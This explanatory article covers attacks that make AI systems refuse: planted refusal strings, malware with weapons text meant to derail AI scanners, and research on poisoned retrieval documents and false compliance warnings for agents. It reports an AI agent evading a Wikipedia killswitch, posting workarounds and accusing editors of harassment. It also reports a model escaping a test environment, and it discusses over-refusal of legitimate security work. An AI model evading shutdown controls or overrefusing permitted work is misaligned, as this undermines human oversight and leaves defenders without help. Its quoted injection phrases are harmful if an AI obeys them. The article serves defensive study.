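According to Anthropic's help page *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, site owners have an official way to control what appears in Claude's answers when Claude searches the web. But this might not cover a coding agent working on a project that its user has already downloaded.

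The string was a crude way to refuse access. It blocked spammers and readers who wanted a summary alike, and both saw a message about safety filters that did not mention the site owner's objection to AI. It also affected only Claude. The blogger cerement (2026), in *of agents and refusals*, knew of no useful equivalent for other companies' models, and worried that merely having a CLAUDE.md file would make visitors think the project welcomed AI-written code.

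### The string on a Wikipedia talk page

In the first week of March 2026, a Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers flagged one of the articles as AI-generated on March 6, and that the account then disclosed it was an AI agent built on Claude. An editor posted the test string on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account.

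Less than a week later the agent was back, answering questions on its talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. An editor posted the string again. This time the agent kept running and posted a complaint that accused the editor of harassment and described the string as "targeted interference" with its part in the discussion. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page as well.

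Accounts of the string's effect conflict. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the killswitch did not work. In *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) also states that the string did not affect its responses. But *The Refusal String Attack*, on the same blog, describes sessions ending every time the agent's scheduled program fetched the talk page. The Wikipedian's explanation, that the string worked at first but later failed because the agent's operator had changed the software, fits all three accounts. An editor found evidence of the change in the program's public code history.

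The editors had good reason to want the agent gone, because English Wikipedia requires bots to get approval and this one had not applied. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's stricter guideline on AI-written text that month, told Reporters' Lab (2026) that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Bryan Jacobs, the operator, called the ban an overreaction and objected to the use of the killswitch.

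Jacobs's objection applies more strongly to the string than to the ban. A block stops an account from editing Wikipedia, but the string ended the agent's whole session, including any unrelated work. Using the string also led the operator to remove it, so the editors could not use it again. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that the agent posted ways around the killswitch on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

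### Why deleting the page was not enough

A language model does not remember earlier messages between requests. When a user sends a new message, the application usually sends the whole conversation again, and the model reads it from the start. This is why a single copy of the string could stop many requests:

1. The user asks Claude to read a web page that contains the string.
2. The application adds the page's text to the conversation, and the request ends in a refusal.
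3. The user asks about something else.
4. The application sends the new question together with the earlier messages, including the page.
5. The string triggers another refusal.

The page's owner could delete the string after step 2 without changing the outcome, because the application already had its own copy. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused part of the conversation before continuing. If an application did not do this, the conversation stayed broken until somebody edited or cleared its history.

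An agent that saves its history between sessions can carry the problem into later ones. clawtom reports that finding the cause of the agent's failures took twelve hours. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so its Wikipedia task was dropped first. The sessions kept failing, presumably because the saved history still contained the string. Jacobs had to clear that history as well as filter new text.

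These failures are easy to miss. Anthropic now warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will not detect it. Refused requests in a batch are also marked as successes.

This matters most when the model is checking someone else's work. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* considers an automated audit in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the audit can end before the first check but leave a record that looks as if it finished normally. Whoever wrote the document has then triggered one rule to evade the others. Malware authors used the same string against AI scanners. Olejnik recommends recording such a run as "assessment incomplete" and repeating it with a method that does not rely on a language model.

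### Filters and the end of the string

Software built on Claude began removing the string before the model could read it. Clawdbot, an open-source assistant later renamed OpenClaw, replaced it with a harmless version in users' messages. Jacobs made a similar replacement in NanoClaw, the program that ran his agent.

The agent's account then proposed a filter for all NanoClaw users in clawtom (2026), *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*. The filter was itself an override rule, a script that would delete the string from the results of web searches and page downloads. A reviewer found that the first version had no effect because it returned the cleaned text under the wrong field name, so NanoClaw discarded it and passed the original text to the model. According to the proposal, the filter stopped the second attack on Wikipedia, but Jacobs's earlier replacement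 more likely stopped it.

The reviewer also objected that slightly altered strings would get past an exact-match filter. A revised version the next day corrected the field name and ignored capitalization. If Claude's own check also required an exact match, most variants that got past the filter would have been harmless.

By May 13, 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* page no longer included the string it had once provided for developers. Frichette reports that as of that month Anthropic had also changed the service so that the string no longer caused a refusal. One of Aphyr's readers had given the company about two days to find out how people were using the string and remove it from the documentation.

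The same reader suggested a narrower fix, in which Claude would accept the string from the developer's own request but not from the material it was reading. Developers could still have used the string for testing, but many applications paste outside text straight into their requests, which makes the two sources hard to separate. Developers can also test without the string by feeding their code a made-up refusal in the format Anthropic documents.

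### How the two triggers compare

| | ChatGPT's blocked names | Claude's test string |
|---|---|---|
| Who could learn the trigger | Anyone who tried the right name, or saw the lists that users shared | Anyone who read Anthropic's documentation |
| Who could plant it | Anyone who could get a name into a user's chat, for example in an image | Anyone who could edit a page, file or message that Claude would read |
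| Who lost by it | ChatGPT users, especially people who shared a blocked name or needed to write one | People using Claude, including some who had no quarrel with whoever planted it |
| How it was repaired | OpenAI unblocked David Mayer, but the other five names still worked in early December 2024 | Operators filtered the string, and Anthropic later disabled it |

The names caused trouble even when nobody meant any harm, because real people have them. The test string was so long and unusual that it would almost never turn up by chance, so ordinary use would have given Anthropic little warning of what happened once people began planting it.

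The string was also much easier to fix. It protected nobody, so Anthropic could disable it and lose only a convenient test, much as Hyatt could delete a bad line from Crafty's opening book. Unblocking Hood's name might have let ChatGPT call him a criminal again. But the name filter handled that risk poorly. OpenAI had agreed to filter out false statements about Hood, and its app blocked true ones too, while the API, which had no such filter, could still produce both.

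## Malware that carries text to make AI scanners refuse

Malware authors plant text in their code to keep AI security tools from examining it, much as site owners planted Claude's test string to make AI agents leave. A request for help building a nuclear weapon makes many models refuse, so the text doesn't need to include a special string.

### How a refusal can let malware through

Security teams use language models for *triage*, a quick first check that decides which suspicious files need closer attention. A typical pipeline works like this:

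1. A program takes a suspicious file, such as a new release of a software package, and extracts its text.
2. It adds instructions that tell a model to act as a malware analyst and report whether the file is dangerous.
3. The model reads the instructions and the file together and writes a verdict.
4. The program acts on the verdict, for example by blocking the package or letting developers install it.

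Malware authors usually obfuscate their code, scrambling it so that people and simple detection rules can't easily tell what it does. Language models are useful here because they can often identify the code's purpose anyway, or at least flag the obfuscation as suspicious, since there would be no reason to hide what a harmless package does.

One way to interfere is to give the model false instructions at step 3. The model receives the analyst's request and the file as a single text, so a sentence in the file stating that the code is safe may influence the verdict. This is prompt injection aimed at the planner, and it succeeds if the model gives the wrong verdict.

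Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that attackers include text that sets off a safety filter so that the scanner gives no verdict at all. The guardrail ends the run, and the program at step 4 receives a refusal. If that program blocks only the packages that the model calls dangerous, it treats the refusal as a clean result and lets the malware through.

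This can work even when the model has understood the file correctly, because the filter is separate from the model.

### False instructions in 2025

The earliest known examples used false instructions. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study from Cisco's security research group Talos, starts with FRUITSHELL, a script from early 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top told AI tools that the file needed no analysis because it only generated prime numbers, but the script contained no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

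Check Point Research described a better-known sample in 2025. Its planted text told the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, Check Point ran the sample through an AI analysis system, which still detected the malware. But when The Stack gave the planted text to consumer chatbots, ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar replied as instructed, while Claude declined to act as a calculator. The Stack's trial is weaker evidence about scanners than Check Point's test, because the chatbots received the text without the malicious code and so had nothing suspicious to report.

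### From a test string to weapons text

At least one malware author tried Claude's test string. Frichette lists this malware, under the name "Vibe reversing", as a case of the technique in real use. Anthropic could disable that string, but it could not stop the filter from reacting to text about weapons, because the filter exists to block help with weapons.

Text about weapons appeared in June 2026 in Hades, a campaign that put malicious code into packages on the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first wave. Socket, the security company that found these files, reported 23 more package versions a day after its first report. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, some were tampered versions of real bioinformatics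 packages, and others had names resembling popular tools. Once a developer's computer loaded one of these packages, hidden code ran an obfuscated script that stole passwords, cloud keys and other credentials.

The script began with a long comment, which a computer skips when it runs the code. The comment contained fake system instructions and, according to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), text about nuclear and biological weapons. Socket thought the comment could confuse the model in a poorly designed scanner, make it refuse, or lead it to classify the file before reaching the malicious part. StepSecurity, which also studied Hades, described instructions for models to ignore the code and report the package as verified and clean.

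Some press reports were more definite than Socket about the effect. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, described the trick as making scanners skip the malware. Socket had described only what the comment appeared to be for and what it might do in weak pipelines. Socket's AI scanner flagged one of the later packages, but that package didn't include the script with the comment, so the detection didn't test the trick.

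In August the security company ESET found a simpler version in a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group. A comment in the script asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported the find on August 31, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) followed in September. According to ESET, the group used the script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine to install MATCHBOIL, a program unique to the group that downloads further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and noted that the group's code in other recent attacks had checked whether well-known analysis tools were running.

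### The fingerprinting script

The next case came from ordinary websites, many of which run fingerprinting scripts that make a visitor's browser draw a hidden picture. Different browsers and graphics hardware draw it slightly differently, which helps the site tell visitors apart or detect bots. In *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, veritas (2026) collected these pictures from a crawl of 10,000 websites, picked the most attractive one and looked up the script that had drawn it.

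Some of the script's functions had names that referred to calculating lethal doses of ricin and aspirin. A string of invisible characters contained a fake order to suspend all safety rules and write guides to cyberattacks, biological weapons, tax evasion and drug use. It also referred to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, probably to trigger censorship in Chinese models.

veritas asked OpenAI's Astra model to make the script readable, explaining that the misleading names seemed to be there to prevent exactly this kind of analysis. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research. Switching on an option called Daybreak Blue made no difference. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did the job when given the same prompt, so the Tiananmen references did not stop it. Astra's refusal alone doesn't show whether a separate filter or the model's own training was responsible.

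The script also contained code that looked like malware. Under certain conditions, it would open files that often hold passwords and would try to download and run a program. But the code discarded the files' contents, and the download address works only inside a private network. This part may have been another decoy, meant to set off cybersecurity filters. If so, whoever wrote the script was using refusal triggers to stop others from copying or studying the code, which a legitimate company might also want to do.

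### JFrog's test of one file

Cohen and colleagues at the security company JFrog tested how different AI tools handle a file of this kind. In June 2026 they used a package from a recent wave of Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware related to Hades. The package kept its real code as cover and ran a malicious script as soon as someone installed it. The script began with text made to look like classified documents about weapon systems.

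The team gave the same file to chatbots, models accessed through their APIs, the coding agent Claude Code and a model running on a local computer.

| Model and setting | Result | What stopped the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in every setting tried, including Claude Code | No verdict | A guardrail |
| Gemini through the API | No verdict | A guardrail |
| Gemini's chatbot | Found the malware | Nothing |
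| ChatGPT | Found the planted text and the malware | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Found the planted text and the malware | Nothing |
| Qwen on a local computer | Found the planted text and the malware | Nothing |

The two Gemini results are good evidence that the guardrail prevented detection, because Gemini could identify the malware when nothing interrupted it. Cohen also watched some of the blocked answers as they appeared. The model began to point out the obfuscated code and even the planted text, and then the guardrail replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal.

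As with KataGo's ban on passing, a better planner would not have helped. A more capable model would have written a better analysis, but the guardrail would still have deleted it.

Cohen points out that a filter checking a whole file would refuse no matter where the text appeared. Putting the text at the top is useful against an agent that reads a file in order, because the agent stops before it reaches any code.

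JFrog tested a single file and did not report how often it repeated each trial. Cohen cautions that the results depend on the settings in use at the time and will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The test also didn't include step 4 of the pipeline, so it shows that the file can prevent a verdict, but not that any company's scanner then approved the package.

### How common it is and how often it works

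Fetterman counted 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that carried text written to influence AI analysis. Talos searches specifically for such text, so the count can't be used to estimate how common it is in malware overall. The count also includes samples with false instructions like FRUITSHELL's, so fewer than 84 carried refusal triggers, perhaps far fewer.

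Many samples in collections like this never reach a victim. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* reports that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 checked 405 malware samples with some connection to AI against records from its customers' computers and networks, and found that only 12 had reached a computer in normal use. That collection was much broader than Fetterman's, since it included fake installers for AI apps and malware that AI had helped to write. UAC-0099's script is more worrying than a typical sample because an active group used it against a real target.

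In Talos's tests, the most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman calls the method cheap but inconsistent. For an attacker, a comment that takes almost no effort to write is worth adding even if it usually fails, as long as it doesn't make the file easier to detect.

Running the scan several times may help against false instructions. If each run had an independent 35% chance of going wrong, three runs would all go wrong about 4% of the time (0.35³). Repetition would help much less against a guardrail, because a filter that has refused a file once will usually refuse it again.

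There is strong evidence that attackers intend to disrupt AI analysis, because the planted comments do nothing when the code runs and some address AI tools directly. There is much less evidence that they succeed. JFrog and veritas showed that refusal text can stop some widely used models, but only in their own trials. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) noted that no public report had identified a model or security product that GuardBreaker had got past. A successful attack might leave little trace, since a scanner that mistakes a refusal for a clean result would not raise an alarm.

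### The cost of strict refusals

Some defenders argue that the guardrails are the problem. Cisco Talos calls the time that security teams lose to unwanted refusals a "safety penalty". Attackers can avoid it by running open-weight models that refuse much less, or by removing a model's safety training. Scale Labs describes wrongful refusals of defenders' requests as a denial of service caused by safety measures.

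Guardrails can also block defenders when no one has planted text to trigger them. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Forkast, the models' guardrails repeatedly blocked them, apparently because evidence of an attack looks much like an attack. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, but Cisco Talos reports that this delayed the response. Many companies would not have had the expertise to switch.

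If real evidence can trigger refusals by accident, an attacker can presumably trigger them more reliably on purpose. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, adds that this weakens one of defenders' main advantages, which is that an intruder normally has to avoid detection at every step while they need to notice only once. An investigation that stalls on a refusal gives the intruder time to finish. Bianco thinks security teams should control their own guardrails and be able to lift particular ones when they have authorisation.

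The reply is that the fault lies in the pipeline. A chatbot is right to refuse when someone asks for help with a nuclear weapon, and its filter may have no reliable way to detect that the request came from a malware sample. The refusal becomes a security hole only because the scanning program was written to treat a refused file as clean. A human analyst who declined to open a file would not then mark it as safe. Cohen accepts that the refusal is usually right in a chat window and that the danger comes from connecting the same model to an automatic scanner.

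Each side has a point about a different kind of harm. When malware gets through because a program misread a refusal, the fault is in the pipeline, and its developers can fix it without weakening any guardrail. The guardrail still causes delays in a better pipeline, which can send the refused file to a person, who then has to do work that the model could have done in seconds. That delay is hard to avoid without giving some users more access than others or letting them run their own models.

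### Repairs

The usual first recommendation is to isolate the file as data. The pipeline puts clear markers around the file's contents and tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence. This should make false instructions less effective, but it is less likely to stop refusals, because a filter that checks the whole input will still find the text about weapons. Astra refused even though veritas had told it that the names in the script were misleading.

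A pipeline could also remove comments and replace function names with neutral ones before the model reads the code. Neither change should affect what most scripts do. The pipeline would have to keep the original code, since the planted text is useful evidence. An attacker could respond by moving the text into parts of the code that are harder to remove.

The most important fix is to treat a refusal as a missing result, not as a clean verdict. Cohen recommends sending a refused file to a conventional scanner, a person or a sandbox (an isolated computer where analysts can run suspicious code safely). BugsToday also recommends escalating refused files. The program therefore has to recognise refusals, even those marked as successful responses.

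The same rule should cover any incomplete analysis, because a scanner that gives up partway through a file hasn't produced a verdict either. ESET mentions a package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's *context window* (the amount of text it can consider at once) before the model reached the malicious code.

Files that a model refuses to analyse can be escalated to another model first. Cisco Talos suggests a gateway that detects refusals and sends those files to a smaller, less restricted model under the defenders' control. This would have worked in JFrog's test, where Qwen, running on a local computer, analysed the file after Claude's guardrail had blocked it. Defenders then have to maintain two systems, and the models may interpret the same request differently. Cisco Talos also advises companies to measure how often their models refuse,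 so they know how much work the fallback will have to handle.

If every refusal goes to a person, attackers can exploit that rule too. ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. Someone could publish hundreds of harmless packages containing text about weapons to bury a malicious one in the analysts' queue. A lightweight automatic check before human review would limit the damage.

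Conventional detection can provide that check because it uses no language model that could be made to refuse. Socket found that the Hades comment did not hide the malware from standard methods, such as searching the code for known patterns or watching what it does when it runs. JFrog's sample also had obvious warning signs. It ran code during installation, even though the package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and have nothing to run.

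The planted text is a warning sign too. Fetterman notes that it has to be in plain text for a model to read it, so defenders can search for it. The fingerprinting script used invisible characters, which a person would miss but a program can easily find, and a long run of them is suspicious. Scanners shouldn't treat planted text as proof of malware, because articles about these attacks and test files for guardrails also contain it. But if scanners generally treated it as a reason to look more closely, attackers would often do better to leave it out.

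## Experiments that make guardrails refuse harmless work

Outsiders rarely learn whether planted text made a malware scanner refuse to read a file. Researchers can measure the effect of planted text by giving a system the same harmless task with and without it and counting the extra refusals. The experiments below all test provoking, since the work is legitimate and the system should do it. Some target a separate guardrail, and others target a model's trained refusals.

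### Short text that blocks a classifier

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) looked for false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard refuses, that an attacker could cause on purpose. Most early research on attacking safeguards looked for false negatives, harmful requests that get through.

Many programs wrap each request to a language model in a template stored in a configuration file. The attacker adds a short piece of text to the user's template, either through a security flaw or by tricking the user into downloading a template that already contains it. Every request then includes that text. If the safety classifier on the server treats the text as dangerous, it blocks all the user's requests, including harmless ones.

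The researchers used an automated search that began with openly harmful requests and looked for shorter, less recognisable text that still made the classifier block safe requests. The search worked best with access to the classifier's internal settings, which are public for Llama Guard, Meta's family of open safety classifiers. About 30 characters of this text made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of safe requests, including general questions, maths and programming. Banning a list of toxic words from the text made it longer but no less effective.

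The attack was weaker when the researchers could only send requests and read the replies. Under that restriction, it blocked about 85% of safe requests on Llama Guard 3 but at most 15.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where they counted the model's own refusals. Text made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% on GPT-4o, so an attacker had to know which safeguard the victim was using. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects newer models from meaningless text. But GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning stage, so something else about its training may be responsible.

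Two existing defences, one of which randomly changes parts of the input, reduced the attack's success but left the classifier catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocking more than 10% of safe ones.

Someone who can edit a user's files could do plenty of other damage, such as stopping the program from running. The main advantage of this attack is that the refusals seem to come from the company running the model, so the user may not look for a cause on their own computer. Once they find the text, they can delete it.

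An attacker with access to a model's training data can also make it refuse harmless requests, without touching the user's computer. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 20 examples that taught it to refuse any request containing an ordinary-looking sentence. It then refused about 78% of safe requests with that sentence, while GPT-4o refused only 12.5%. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a more selective attack, aimed at a chosen topic such as one profession or political party. Two poisoned Llama models refused about three-quarters of harmless requests on the chosen topic, but refusals on unrelated topics stayed at around 2%, so most users would have noticed nothing wrong.

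An attacker can also make a guardrail fail by delaying its verdict rather than changing it. Some guardrails are language models that reason in words before deciding whether an agent's action is safe. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that text planted in material the agent fetches can make such a guardrail produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. In complete systems, the delay grew by up to 148 times. If the guardrail runs out of time, the system has to either let the action through unchecked, which allows the attacker to evade the guardrail, or block it, which causes a denial of service.

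### One document that makes a retrieval system refuse

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, then gives the best few to a language model along with the question. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can on a wiki or forum, they can get their own text to the model without breaking into the system.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, built TabooRAG, an attack on such systems. The attacker can add one document per question but can't see inside the target system or practise on it. The document discusses the subject of the question and makes the answer look dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted, without instructing the system to refuse. In the paper's example, the user asks a harmless question about someone's identity, and the planted document is a fake court order that restricts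 disclosure.

The researchers tuned each document on a stand-in system of their own. They kept a document if it ranked high enough in a search and made the stand-in model refuse. This took about nine language model calls per question, compared with nearly 4,000 for an earlier attack that adjusted its text by repeatedly testing the target.

The experiment tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three public collections. The results count only questions that a model could answer without the attack. Under attack, the models failed to answer between 46% and 94.5% of these questions, depending on the model and the collection. GPT-5.2 failed on 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% in the three collections. When it received the planted document, it failed to answer more than nine times in ten. In the first two collections, most of the attack's failures against GPT-5.2 happened because the search did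 not retrieve that document. In the third, the search always retrieved it.

The count includes replies in which a model only said it was unable to answer, so some may not have been safety refusals. But Li and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five open models, and many of the planted documents shifted it towards the pattern that openly harmful requests produce. This suggests that the models' safety training was involved.

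Rival attacks that tell the model to refuse can work well if nobody filters the documents. One made GPT-5.2 refuse 87.7% of questions in the third collection. A filter that removes documents containing suspicious instructions reduced this to zero, but TabooRAG still blocked 76% of questions because its planted documents contained only false claims.

### Why the documents work on other models

Text made for Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect on GPT-4o, but TabooRAG's documents transferred much better between models. Documents tuned on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of the questions in one collection, even though GPT-5.2 is a far more capable model from a different company.

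Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment homogeneity. Companies train their models to refuse in much the same areas, such as physical harm, social bias and breaking the law, so a document that triggers a refusal on legal grounds in one model will probably do so in another. An attacker can therefore test documents on a free model at home before using them against a different one.

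As further evidence, the same documents worked on different models much more often than chance would explain. The reactions of models from other families also helped predict whether a given model would refuse. Given one question that the model had refused and one that it had answered, a predictor based on those reactions rated the refused one as the likelier refusal about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor based on the words in the question and document did no better than guessing within a single model and collection, although it was trained on only 200 examples.

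This overlap shows that the models share a weakness, but doesn't prove that safety training caused it. The same overlap would appear if some fake documents were more convincing than others, or if some questions had weaker evidence on the other side. Comparing the models with versions that had no safety training would be a more direct test.

None of the defences worked consistently. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 68.5% to 43.8% in one collection but did almost nothing in the other two. A fake-news detector helped in two collections. Checking the refusal in a second step barely helped, because the planted document had supplied a plausible reason to refuse.

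The attacker still has to guess what people will ask, since each document is written for one question. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on copies of public collections, so the results don't show how long such a document would stay on a real wiki with active editors.

### Answers that say nothing

When a system refuses, the user can at least see that something has gone wrong. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied "soft failures", in which a system replies fluently and stays on the subject but never gives a useful answer. For example, when a user asks where the song "Hotel California" came from, the system discusses the song at length and mentions invented disagreements between sources, but doesn't commit to an answer.

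The attacker again plants one document per question, but this time can also send questions to the target and read its answers. A language model scores how useful each answer is, and the attack adjusts the document until the score falls into a low range just above outright refusal. In the main test, 80% to 98% of answers were soft failures across three sets of 100 questions and three open models. Outright refusals stayed below 15%, and there were none in the set of financial questions.

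Here the program receives what looks like a finished answer, so treating refusals as missing results, as malware scanners should, would not help. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports that an automatic test for refusals found practically none.

The main results come from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which were already old in 2026, with only limited tests on commercial models. The paper's claim that safety training is the weakness is also debatable, since a careful reader who found a document reporting that the sources disagree might hedge too. Soft failures are less like an override rule than anything else in this section because they lack the clear trigger and response of a refusal.

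### False compliance warnings for agents

Agents that use tools can send emails, publish documents and change records, so their mistakes may be hard to undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents stop when they should. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. Each pair has one version in which the agent should act and another in which a single change, such as contradictory records or a missing tool, gives it a good reason to refuse or ask first.

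Agents were too willing to act. On average, the 17 models correctly handled 80.6% of the first kind but only 59.1% of the second. When told to cancel a flight and book another on contradictory terms, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the problem. Such results give developers a reason to tell their agents to be more careful.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested how an attacker could exploit that advice. The attacker can write only in low-trust places, such as the text of an outside document, and plants a notice there claiming that the item is under an urgent compliance hold and that nobody may publish, send or act on it. The official records still show the item as approved, so the agent should do the task, perhaps after checking.

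Xiao took the 63 pairs from *AgentAbstain* that involve conflicting evidence or a risk discovered partway through. In 51 of them, the agent would see the false warning while doing the task. In the other 12, the tools left out the text field containing the warning, so the attack couldn't reach the agent. Each of the 51 new pairs consists of the ordinary task without the warning and the same task with it.

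The measure is *induced over-abstention*, the share of pairs in which the agent completes the ordinary task but fails when the warning is present. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the agents' final responses. Xiao ran every task once under the benchmark's usual instructions and once with a "caution-first" instruction added:

| Model | Over-abstention, usual instructions | Over-abstention, caution first | Ordinary tasks completed, usual → caution first |
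|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% → 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% → 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% → 71% |

With the new instruction, the false warning stopped Gemini on 44 of 51 tasks, up from 5. A developer who tested the instruction only on ordinary tasks would have missed this, because Gemini completed 96% of them with or without the instruction. KataGo's ban on passing also looked harmless in ordinary games.

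The over-abstention count understates how much the caution-first instruction affected GPT-5.4. The count rose by only 7, from 14 to 21, but GPT-5.4 failed 17 warning tasks that it had completed under the usual instructions and completed none that it had previously failed. The instruction made GPT-5.4 easier to stop with a fake notice, but it also made it fail more ordinary tasks, and the count excludes pairs in which the agent fails the ordinary task too.

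The caution-first instruction required the agent to look for any sign of risk, including warnings and holds, and to stop and report to the user if it found one. An agent that stopped at the false notice was following its developer's instruction. The results are good evidence against telling an agent to stop at every warning, but they don't show that all advice to be careful has this effect.

In one of DeepSeek's runs, the agent noticed that the file's own record listed it as approved, with no restrictions. It pointed out that this contradicted the notice, but treated the notice as authoritative anyway and stopped. On another task under the same instruction, it checked the official status and carried on.

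The test was easier on the agents than a real attack in one respect, because the notice included a label saying it was unverified and came from an unknown outside source. A real attacker would leave that out. Even with the label and under the usual instructions, the notice stopped between a tenth and just over a quarter of tasks.

Xiao repeated part of the experiment three times with GPT-5.4, on 15 pairs that involved analysing documents. The model completed 64% of the tasks with false warnings under the usual instructions and 31% under instructions that put caution first, so the effect was not an accident of a single run. A remaining weakness is that GPT-5.4 was both one of the models tested and the judge.

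### The same risk as a warning and as facts

Xiao also tested whether agents react to the risk itself or to the language of warnings. In seven document-analysis tasks, the document was under a litigation hold, a restriction connected with a court case. One version of each task announced the hold in an emphatic notice forbidding anyone to use the document. The other stated it as plain facts, with a case number, a subpoena and an entry in the records. The benchmark required the agent to stop in both versions.

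DeepSeek stopped in 100% of runs in response to the notice and 0% in response to the facts, compared with 95% and 48% for GPT-5.4 and 43% and 14% for Gemini. In one run, DeepSeek read the facts, described the document as approved and emailed it to all employees. An agent that reacts to alarming language can therefore miss real problems as well as stop harmless work.

Seven tasks are very few. If the wording made no difference, each task where the two versions gave different results would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all seven going the same way would be

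2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64, or about 0.016.

DeepSeek's result is the strongest that seven tasks could produce on this test. The differences for the other two models could easily be due to chance. When Xiao repeated the comparison on seven publishing tasks, DeepSeek showed no difference and Gemini showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

The two versions also differed in more than tone, because an agent given the facts had to work out for itself what the notice explicitly prohibited. A real litigation hold mainly requires people to preserve documents, so an agent that read the facts and still sent the report out had not obviously misunderstood them. Xiao acknowledges both problems. A fairer test would state the same prohibition in calm language.

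### Checking a warning before stopping

Xiao's repair, called Verify-Before-Abstain, makes the agent consider a warning's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and so how far to trust it. Each record carries a label for its source, such as an official system or an unverified outsider. The agent then follows these steps:

1. If a warning comes from a verified source, stop and report it.
2. If it comes only from an untrusted source, look for confirmation in the official records, with a checking tool or in the material itself.
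3. If the records confirm the warning, or the material really does contain something harmful such as private medical data, stop.
4. If nothing supports it, do the task and perhaps mention the warning.

The table gives the share of tasks with false warnings that each agent completed. There were 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

| Tasks and model | Usual instructions | Caution first | Verification |
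|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Documents, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Documents, Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing, GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing, Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The verification instruction beats the caution-first instruction in every row, but the caution-first results were poor. Compared with the usual instructions, verification gained DeepSeek three document tasks, GPT-5.4 one and Gemini none. In publishing, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly worse with verification than with no added instruction. Most of the recovery therefore comes from removing the harm done by the caution-first instruction.

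Verification is worth the extra checking only if it also makes agents better at stopping for real risks. Xiao tested this with seven tasks of each kind in which the material did contain confidential data. In the document tasks, DeepSeek leaked data in no tasks under the usual instructions and in one with verification, while GPT-5.4 leaked none either way. In the publishing tasks, leaks with verification fell from four to one for Gemini and from three to two for DeepSeek, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. The samples are too small to tell whether verification protects confidential data better or worse.

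Xiao then gave the attacker more power, first by letting it forge the label so that the false warning appeared to come from an official system, while the official records stayed correct. This made little difference in the document tasks because the agents compared the warning with the records instead of relying on the label. They stopped in 0% to 20% of cases. In publishing, the forgery raised the rate at which Gemini stopped from 25% to 38%.

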